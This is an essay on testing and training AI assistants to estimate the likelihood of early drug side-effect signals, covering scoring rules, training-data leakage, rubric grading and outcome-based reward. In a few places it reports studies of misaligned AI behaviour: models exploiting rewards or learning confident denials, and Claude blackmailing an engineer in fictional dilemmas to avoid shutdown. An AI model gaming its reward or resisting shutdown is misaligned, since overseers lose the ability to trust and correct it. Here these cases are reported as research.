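Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often an assistant is right, is not enough by itself. An assistant that always answers 20% is perfectly calibrated when 20 of the 100 suspicions are true, but it can't help a patient tell a dangerous drug from a safe one. The assistant in the table's last row is far more useful, even though it is badly calibrated because every suspicion it gave 60% was true. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a forecaster who gives each of 100 cardinals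 a 1% chance of becoming pope, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show who is more likely to be elected.

Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score, calibration and the logarithmic score together. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and it penalizes false certainty more than the Brier score does. If a suspicion is true, answering 0.1% instead of 2% raises the Brier score only from 0.960 to 0.998, but lowers the logarithmic score from −3.9 to −6.9. That suits early signals, where a confident denial can do great harm, but a few wrongly labelled questions can ruin a good assistant's result.

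None of these scores accounts for what a mistake would do to the patient. If a side effect is real and fatal, but a blood test would catch it early, the difference between answering 1% and 10% may decide whether the patient has the test. That difference changes the average Brier score over 100 questions by less than 0.002. Testers could set an action threshold for each question, using the formula from the section on alarms, and count how often the assistant's probability falls on the wrong side of it.

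Testers should also compare the assistant with a simple statistical method based on counts of reports, because an assistant that reads the studies and still does no better isn't adding much. Harpaz and colleagues tried the FDA's own such method on their set. With reports up to late 2013, it had an 81% chance of ranking a randomly chosen real effect above a randomly chosen unrelated pair. The chance was 70% with reports only up to the end of 2007, about five years before the label changes.

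### When the model already knows the outcome

The training data for a 2026 model probably includes the claim that semaglutide can cause NAION. If the model is given the evidence from August 2024 and answers 60%, it may have weighed the study well, or it may be drawing on the EMA's later decision.

Even a vague memory of the outcomes is enough to spoil the test. Suppose an assistant with no judgment would answer 20% every time if it knew nothing of the outcomes, but its memory moves each answer halfway towards the truth. It then answers 60% for the true suspicions and 10% for the false ones. The best assistant in the table gives the same answers, and they cut the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.04.

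*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) gives the general formula. If memory moves an answer a fraction w of the way to the outcome, it removes w(2 − w) of the Brier score. Moving the answer halfway therefore removes three quarters of the score, and moving it 30% of the way removes about half. The score falls most when the outcome surprised people and the training text covered it well. Famous reversals such as the bacterial theory of ulcers would therefore be among the worst test questions.

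Language models already contain a good deal of information about the OMOP pairs. In *Probing Large Language Model Hidden States for Adverse Drug Reaction Knowledge*, Berkowitz, Weissenbacher and colleagues (2025) gave drug names to Gemma-2-9b, a small model from 2024, and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity. The classifier had a 90% to 96% chance of ranking a real effect above an unrelated pair, depending on the outcome. It may have relied partly on the type of drug, so this doesn't prove the model had memorised the list. Still, a good score on OMOP could come from knowledge of old drugs and reveal little about how an assistant handles new evidence.

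Telling the model to pretend it is still August 2024 doesn't solve the problem. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), such instructions fail because models can't reliably judge which parts of their knowledge come from after a given date. The paper proposes a program that breaks the model's reasoning into claims, checks the date of each, and has the model answer again if any are too recent. This should catch a statement such as "EMA later confirmed the link", but is less likely to catch a memory that shifts the number without appearing in the reasoning.

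The choice of questions can also give away the outcome. Suppose a tester in 2026 keeps only questions that already have an answer. If one of them asks whether EMA will list a certain side effect before 2030, the answer must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2030. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset had this kind of flaw, and at least 10% in another. They recommend using a question only if every possible answer could be checked by the time of the test.

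### Ways to hide the outcome

#### Signals newer than the knowledge cutoff

A model can't remember an outcome that nobody knew when its training ended, so testers could limit the test to suspicions settled after its knowledge cutoff. But a model may know about events after its published cutoff. Paleka and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly dated a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents to 15 November. It may have guessed, because newspapers in October had discussed a visit. It is still safer to leave a gap of several months after the cutoff, or to use only outcomes from after the model's release.

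That leaves few questions. EMA's safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals in 2025, so six months might supply about 30, and perhaps only a handful would prove true. The questions also go out of date, because the next model's training data may include the answers.

Comparing a model's scores before and after its cutoff is a common but unreliable way to look for leakage. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on forecasting questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. No model could have memorised an answer, yet four did noticeably better on the older questions, the pattern testers take for leakage. This is probably because a model knows more about the period just before its cutoff, and that knowledge becomes less useful with time. For the same reason, a fair comparison between two assistants should use questions from the same months.

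Web search can leak the outcome even when it isn't in the model's training data. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. A search engine might likewise rank old papers about semaglutide and the optic nerve higher because of what doctors learned later. Using a fixed set of documents reduces this risk, provided that whoever selects them doesn't also rely on hindsight.

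#### Disguised names

Testers could replace "semaglutide" with "drug A" or a made-up word, much as Mo and colleagues did to see whether models would accept absurd treatments. If this prevents leakage, thousands of old suspicions would be usable again, but no published study seems to have tested whether it does.

Disguising a drug is difficult because the details that make a suspicion plausible also identify the drug. A weekly injection that imitates a gut hormone, reduces appetite and may damage the optic nerve is almost certainly semaglutide or a close relative. If the tester removes those details, the assistant can't use pharmacology to estimate the prior odds, and the test no longer measures the judgment that a patient needs. Testers could ask the assistant to name the disguised drug and drop every question where it succeeds, but an assistant that fails may still remember enough of the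 story to inflate its score.

Disguising the drug's name is probably most useful as a check. If an assistant gives NAION a 60% chance under the drug's real name and 25% under a false one, with the same pharmacology in both versions, it was relying on something other than the documents.

#### Models trained only on older text

A model trained only on text from before 1984 could assess the evidence on ulcers without hindsight, but it would be of little use for judging a current assistant. Zhang and Stadie point out that its cutoff would have to come before every question in the test, which would make it too outdated to stand in for the model people use.

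Their alternative is to compare the assistant with an older model whose training ended before the outcomes were known. Suppose a new model has a Brier score of 0.08 on suspicions settled before its cutoff and 0.15 on later ones, a gap of 0.07. An older model from the same company, which couldn't have seen either group of outcomes, scores 0.14 and 0.16, a gap of 0.02. The later suspicions were apparently a little harder for both models. The remaining 0.05 of the new model's gap is the estimated effect of leakage, so its corrected score on the earlier suspicions is 0.13.

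Zhang and Stadie checked the method on pairs of models, deliberately training one model in each pair on the answers. The method detected this leakage and found none in the clean models. However, it assumes that, without leakage, both models' scores would have changed by the same amount between the two groups. If the older model is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, the new model's better knowledge will be counted as leakage.

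#### Live questions

Testers can also ask about suspicions that are still open, store the answers and score them once the outcome is known. The outcome can't leak because it doesn't exist yet when the assistant answers. Paleka and colleagues call this method the gold standard.

A live test is slow, though. The suspicion about NAION took eleven months to get from the first published study to EMA's conclusion, and many suspicions take years or are never settled. By then, people will be using other models. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that 62% of randomised trials of medical AI that named a model had tested one from a discontinued family. They suggest designing trials so that researchers can replace the model. For a live test, that would mean keeping a list of open suspicions and asking each new model the same questions.

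An assistant can also score well on live questions by copying or by luck. One with web search may repeat the probability that human forecasters have published, so testers should check whether its forecasts are more accurate than theirs. If a third of the open suspicions concern GLP-1 drugs, an assistant that treats the whole class as dangerous might get the best score by luck. Testing in several separate periods, with different drugs in the news, would make that result harder to repeat.

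Questions that are still unsettled are the best basis for deciding how far to trust an assistant's probabilities. But developers can't wait years for the answers when they compare two versions, so they also need to test on past suspicions that have since been confirmed or ruled out. These should preferably be obscure cases settled after the assistant's training cutoff. Developers also need to run an older model on the same cases to check whether the answers leaked into the newer model's training data.

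### Grading the answer to the patient

Unlike a probability, a written answer can't be scored by arithmetic alone, so many developers use another AI model to grade it against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, uses this method on 5,000 conversations about health. Physicians wrote the criteria, and each criterion that an answer meets adds or subtracts points.

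OpenAI uses a similar method to check whether its models follow its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts, each with a short rubric, that cover 225 clauses of the document. GPT-5 Thinking reads the Spec, the conversation and the rubric, and scores the answer from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the answer passes if the median score is 6 or 7.

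The set averages fewer than three prompts per clause, too few to show much about any one kind of question, and Guo and Wolfe call it a "low-resolution" view. GPT-5 Thinking was the grader and also got the highest mark of the models compared. It may be the most compliant, but that would be easier to believe if the grader came from another company.

A rubric written from the current consensus can mark a correct early warning as an error. Suppose a patient asked in August 2024 whether semaglutide could be behind a sudden loss of vision, and the rubric came from the official product information:

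- 5 points for saying that semaglutide is not known to cause loss of vision
- minus 5 points for suggesting that it might
- 5 points for telling the patient to get urgent care

Under this rubric, the answer "Semaglutide doesn't cause this, but see a doctor today" would earn 10 points, and "One study has linked semaglutide to a rare condition that causes this, though nobody has confirmed it, so see a doctor today" would earn 0. A developer who used the rubric to choose between two versions of an assistant would pick the one that denied a real side effect. The scoring in the *BMJ Open* study of five chatbots has the same weakness.

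Rewriting the rubric after EMA's decision would only replace one official answer with another. The criteria should depend on the evidence available on the stated date, and not on which side later proved right. For an early signal, they could be:

- The answer correctly describes who had looked for the effect by that date, and how well.
- It reports the official position accurately. It may disagree if it gives a reason that the documents support.
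- Any probability it gives or clearly implies falls within a range that several specialists set beforehand from the same documents.
- It loses points for certainty in either direction.
- Its advice would be sensible whether the suspicion proved true or false.
- It loses points for using evidence from after the stated date.

The grader needs the same dated documents as the assistant. Otherwise, a grading model with no information about a new study may mark an accurate description of it as made up.

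Guo and Wolfe tested their rubrics by writing sample answers, having people label each as compliant or not, and checking that the rubric's scores matched the labels. For early signals, testers could write four samples: a measured warning, a flat denial, an exaggerated alarm and a noncommittal answer. If the measured warning doesn't score highest, the rubric needs rewriting. They should then try the same criteria on the July 2023 suspicion about suicidal thoughts. A measured answer should score well there too, even though the suspicion later proved unfounded.

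The specialists' range is the rubric's weak point. A panel of stomach doctors in 1984 might have given the bacterial theory of ulcers no more than a 5% chance, and any assistant that took Marshall and Warren seriously would have lost marks. The panel should therefore include people who disagree, and its range should be wide. The Brier score provides a check because it is based on the eventual outcome, not the panel's opinion. If an assistant's estimates keep falling outside the specialists' range but earn a better Brier score than theirs, the range should change.

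## How training could reward good handling of early signals

The previous section described a scoring rubric that gives a flat denial 10 points and an accurate early warning 0. Such a rubric does more damage in training than in a test. In reinforcement learning, which follows a language model's initial training on text, the model writes several answers to each question and a grader scores them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the grader uses last year's product information, the model will learn to deny side effects that officials haven't accepted yet.

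### What current training rewards

Developers often base the scores on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which they would choose. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that these raters penalise admissions of uncertainty and often prefer a confident, slightly wrong answer to a hedged, accurate one. If so, "No, your drug doesn't affect periods" would score higher than "Probably not, but there is about a one-in-five chance". A rater who already blames the drug might make the opposite error and prefer an answer that agrees.

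Right-or-wrong marking has a similar effect. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, imagine two models. Model A answers "I don't know" when it is unsure and never makes anything up. Model B is the same, except that it always guesses when unsure. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, Model B scores higher, because some of its guesses are right and wrong guesses lose no points. Developers who choose between versions by such scores will keep choosing Model B. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

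The best guess about an early signal is usually "no." If a suspicion has a 17% chance of being true, answering "no" scores 0.83 points on average, "yes" scores 0.17, and "nobody knows yet" scores zero.

Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main tests, because a few extra tests for made-up answers won't outweigh all the others. Giving some credit for "I don't know" would help, but that answer fits both a suspicion with a 2% chance of being true and one with a 40% chance, and a patient may need to treat them differently. Training has to reward accurate probabilities to teach an assistant that difference.

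### Adding calibration to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence after each answer, and used this reward:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the squared term is the Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest, at p², when the model states a confidence of p. A model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly. The table applies this to the suspicion with a 17% chance of being true.

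| Answer | Stated confidence | Average reward, right or wrong only | Average reward with calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 100% | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| No | 83% | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| No | 50% | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Yes | 17% | 0.17 | 0.03 |

The formula needs both parts. If the reward were only the Brier term, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in it.

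Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. After ordinary right-or-wrong training, its calibration error (the average gap between its stated confidence and how often it was right) was 0.37. With the new reward, the error was 0.03 and accuracy was almost the same (62.1% instead of 63.0%). Telling the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced the error only to 0.34.

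The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.40 before either kind of training, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 after training with the new reward. An average gap of 21 percentage points is still large, and the model sometimes assigned high confidence to contradictory answers.

For early signals, the bigger limitation is that the formula rewards a model for estimating how likely its answer is to match the answer key. If the key records a mistaken consensus, the model will learn the mistake and still appear very well calibrated.

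### Training on questions that have since resolved

Forecasting researchers score predictions against later events instead of a fixed answer key. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) gave a model news published before a certain date and asked for the probability of a later event. A separate model, which could read later news, determined what had happened. The trained model's reward was the logarithmic score of its forecast, and all the events took place after its knowledge cutoff.

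Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, did the same with hospital records. They cut off each patient's notes at a random point and asked, for example, whether the patient would need dialysis before leaving hospital. They took the answer from the later notes.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, went further by letting the model search for its own evidence and asking it the same question on several dates before the event. The table compares the three studies' Brier scores with what an uninformed forecaster would get. (AlphaBet adds up the errors for every possible outcome, so its scores run from 0 to 2.)

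| Test questions | Uninformed forecast | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 293 from the forecasting site Metaculus | 0.25 (always 50%) | 0.247 | 0.179 |
| 500 about hospital patients | 0.200 (always the base rate) | 0.199 | 0.145 |
| 230 events in AlphaBet's main test | 0.771 (all outcomes equally likely) | 0.731 | 0.626 |

Before training, the first two models were hardly better than giving the same number every time. Training on outcomes made them useful, and on Metaculus it let a model with 32 billion parameters beat one with 235 billion. But none of the trained models was a leading one, and a stronger model may have less to gain. GPT-5 scored 0.146 on the hospital questions without any special training.

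AlphaBet's results are encouraging for early signals because training on several dates per event helped most when the outcome was far off. Compared with training on one date, it improved the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, but by only 0.017 for those made in the last three days. Some of the improvement may come from having more training material, since the model was trained on 3,965 combinations of event and date instead of 1,028.

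Details of the reward can undo these benefits. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 52,000 questions drawn from news articles. With a reward equivalent to Damani and colleagues' formula, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, because a guess with a 5% chance of being right earned only 0.0025 on average, hardly more than the 0 for answering "Unknown". After Chandak and colleagues added an extra point for a correct answer, the same guess earned about 0.05 on average, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

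Ye and colleagues found another problem in a common training method. It compares several answers to the same question by subtracting their average reward from each answer's reward and dividing by the spread of the rewards. The division makes all questions count about equally, but it also distorts the probabilities the model gives. By their formula, if a model's answers to a yes-or-no question cluster around an accurate 20%, the division pushes them towards about 6%. In their experiments it made the forecasts overconfident, but the model picked the right outcome about as often as before, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Leaving out the division fixes the overconfidence, but a model trained with it on suspected side effects could learn to dismiss them too firmly.

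### Training on dated evidence about drugs

The same method could work for early signals. A developer would give the model dated documents like those in the test described earlier, and reward it according to how well its probability matched what later studies found.

For example, the August 2024 documents on semaglutide and NAION would include the first study and the product information, which didn't mention the condition. An answer key based on the product information would score an answer of 2% above an answer of 40%. Later studies supported the link, so a reward based on the outcome would penalise the 2% answer by 0.96 and the 40% answer by 0.36. For the July 2023 suspicion about suicidal thoughts, later reviews found no link, so the penalty would be 0.16 for 40% and almost nothing for 2%. To do well on both, a model would have to find something in the documents that distinguishes the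 two cases.

No published study seems to have trained a model on suspected side effects in this way. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) uses a similar design to test models on drug development. The models predict whether a drug target will enter its first clinical trial for a disease, with and without a dated set of evidence. Comparing the answers helps show whether a model is using the evidence or relying on prior knowledge. A developer could add the same comparison to training on drug signals.

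### Objections to the proposal

#### Few signals ever resolve

Most published suspicions are never properly tested, as an earlier section showed, so a model can't learn from their outcomes. Turtel and colleagues discarded news questions that their second model couldn't resolve with confidence. Doing the same with drug signals would bias the training, because researchers prefer to test plausible suspicions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 suspicions are true, and researchers test only 150, of which 60 are true. A model trained on those 150 would learn that 40% of suspicions prove true, when the real share is 10%.

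Developers could add outcomes that don't depend on anyone suspecting a drug. *A novel language model for predicting serious adverse event results* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 22,107 clinical trials to predict which of two groups would have the higher proportion of serious adverse events. The best model, using only what researchers had registered before each trial, had an AUC of 77.6%, where 50% is guessing. Trials provide many such safety results, but in a small trial one group may have more events by chance, so the results are noisy evidence of what a drug causes.

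This only partly answers the objection. Researchers would have to investigate a random sample of the untested suspicions to learn what share are true, but some reactions are too rare for any feasible study. A model's probabilities for those reactions would remain unchecked.

#### Institutions decide the outcomes

If the reward depends on whether a regulator later lists a side effect, the model will learn to predict regulators' decisions. It would have been rewarded for predicting Australia's warning about suicidal thoughts, even though that warning was precautionary. Using a second model to determine outcomes has the same problem if that model relies on official statements. Hospital records have a similar weakness, because unrecorded events are counted as not having happened.

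Developers can reduce the problem by taking outcomes from the studies themselves and leaving out cases that competent researchers still disagree about. Even a regulator's later decision is usually a better guide than its statement at the time, because it draws on more evidence.

Training on outcomes can teach a model to anticipate corrections that researchers make within a few years. It can't teach a model to anticipate corrections they have yet to make, and a whole field can share a mistake for decades. A model trained in 1975 on the outcomes known by then would have lost points for taking the bacterial theory of ulcers seriously.

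#### Dismissal is usually right

If only one suspicion in a hundred is true, a model that always answers 0.1% will almost never suffer a large penalty. Changing its answer to an honest 1% would improve its average Brier score by less than 1%, which is a weak incentive. The logarithmic score would improve by about 20%, so it is a better reward for rare harms. (It can't simply replace the Brier term in Damani and colleagues' formula, where it could make a deliberately wrong answer pay. That danger doesn't arise when the question is fixed and the model supplies only a probability.)

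Developers can also train on extra true suspicions and correct the model's probabilities afterwards. If half the suspicions in training are true but only one in six is true in practice, dividing the model's odds by five turns an answer of 50% into 17%.

The hospital study suggests that a model can learn to do more than predict the overall rate every time. Only a quarter of the events happened, but among the tenth of cases the trained model rated most likely, events were about three times as common as overall. This is a good reply to the objection, although someone still needs to check it with harms much rarer than one in four.

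#### A model may learn only to sound cautious

A cautious tone does not increase the reward if the reward depends only on the probability the model gives. Developers can also penalise evasive answers that give no probability. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) tested two penalties for such answers, 1 (the worst possible Brier score) and 0.25 (the score for an answer of 50%).

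Still, part of the improvement from this kind of training comes from more cautious default probabilities, not from better reading of evidence. Ye and colleagues gave the same articles to the trained and untrained versions of their model, and the trained version's Brier score was about 0.06 better. When they gave both versions only the question, it was still 0.035 better, so more than half of the advantage didn't depend on the articles. These defaults are useful, but a patient who asks about a new study needs a model that can judge the study.

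Longer explanations aren't good evidence of judgement either. In the hospital study, an AI judge preferred the trained model's reasoning, which the researchers describe as more detailed, in 84% of comparisons. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that with reinforcement learning alone, its model exploited the reward and produced incomplete reasoning. The researchers first had to teach it the style of scientific argument by training it on examples.

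A better check is to change one important fact and see whether the model's probability estimate moves by a sensible amount. If the five patients in a report turn out to be one patient described five times, the estimate should fall sharply. Developers could also use pairs of cases that differ in one fact for training, but they would need specialists to decide how far each estimate should move. They would also have to grade the written answer to the patient, as in a test.

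### Whether the training would carry over to other fields

Calibration can partly carry over from one kind of question to another. Chandak and colleagues found that training on news forecasts also improved calibration on three general tests of knowledge and reasoning. But those tests had settled answers, so the result doesn't show that a model trained on drug signals would judge an outbreak or a suspected fault in a car any better.

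Research on AI behaviour suggests that explaining the reasons for good answers may help. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an assistant behaved well reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

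They then used conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. These conversations were much less like the test, but they worked as well as a set of text about test-like dilemmas that was about 28 times as large. The model also did better on a broader audit. The quality of the explanations mattered. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, the rate was 19%.

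For early signals, the equivalent would be examples from several fields that explain why five cases of a very rare illness can be stronger evidence than fifty headaches. However, Kutasov and colleagues measured whether a model behaved well, not whether it judged evidence well. A model may understand why background rates matter and still get the rate wrong.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from training on documents that show AI systems behaving well or badly. The effects of the bad examples tended to disappear after later training in reasoning, and neither kind of document made much difference in realistic conversations and tasks. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning. The two companies used different models and documents, so it is unclear which result would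 apply to teaching an AI how to weigh evidence.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, was writing seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, so the company evidently doesn't regard the problem as solved. Developers should expect training on drug signals to improve answers about drugs, and should test whether it helps elsewhere.

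Developers could test this by leaving a field out of training. They could train a model on suspected side effects, then give it dated evidence about outbreaks. Even a model that had learned to weigh evidence well might start from the wrong odds. About one in six of the statistical drug alerts described earlier led to a label change, but PAHO substantiated only about one in 15 of its outbreak signals. Developers should therefore run the test twice, once with the new field's base rate among the documents and once without it. If the model does well only when it has the base rate, it has learned to weigh evidence but still needs someone to supply the starting odds.
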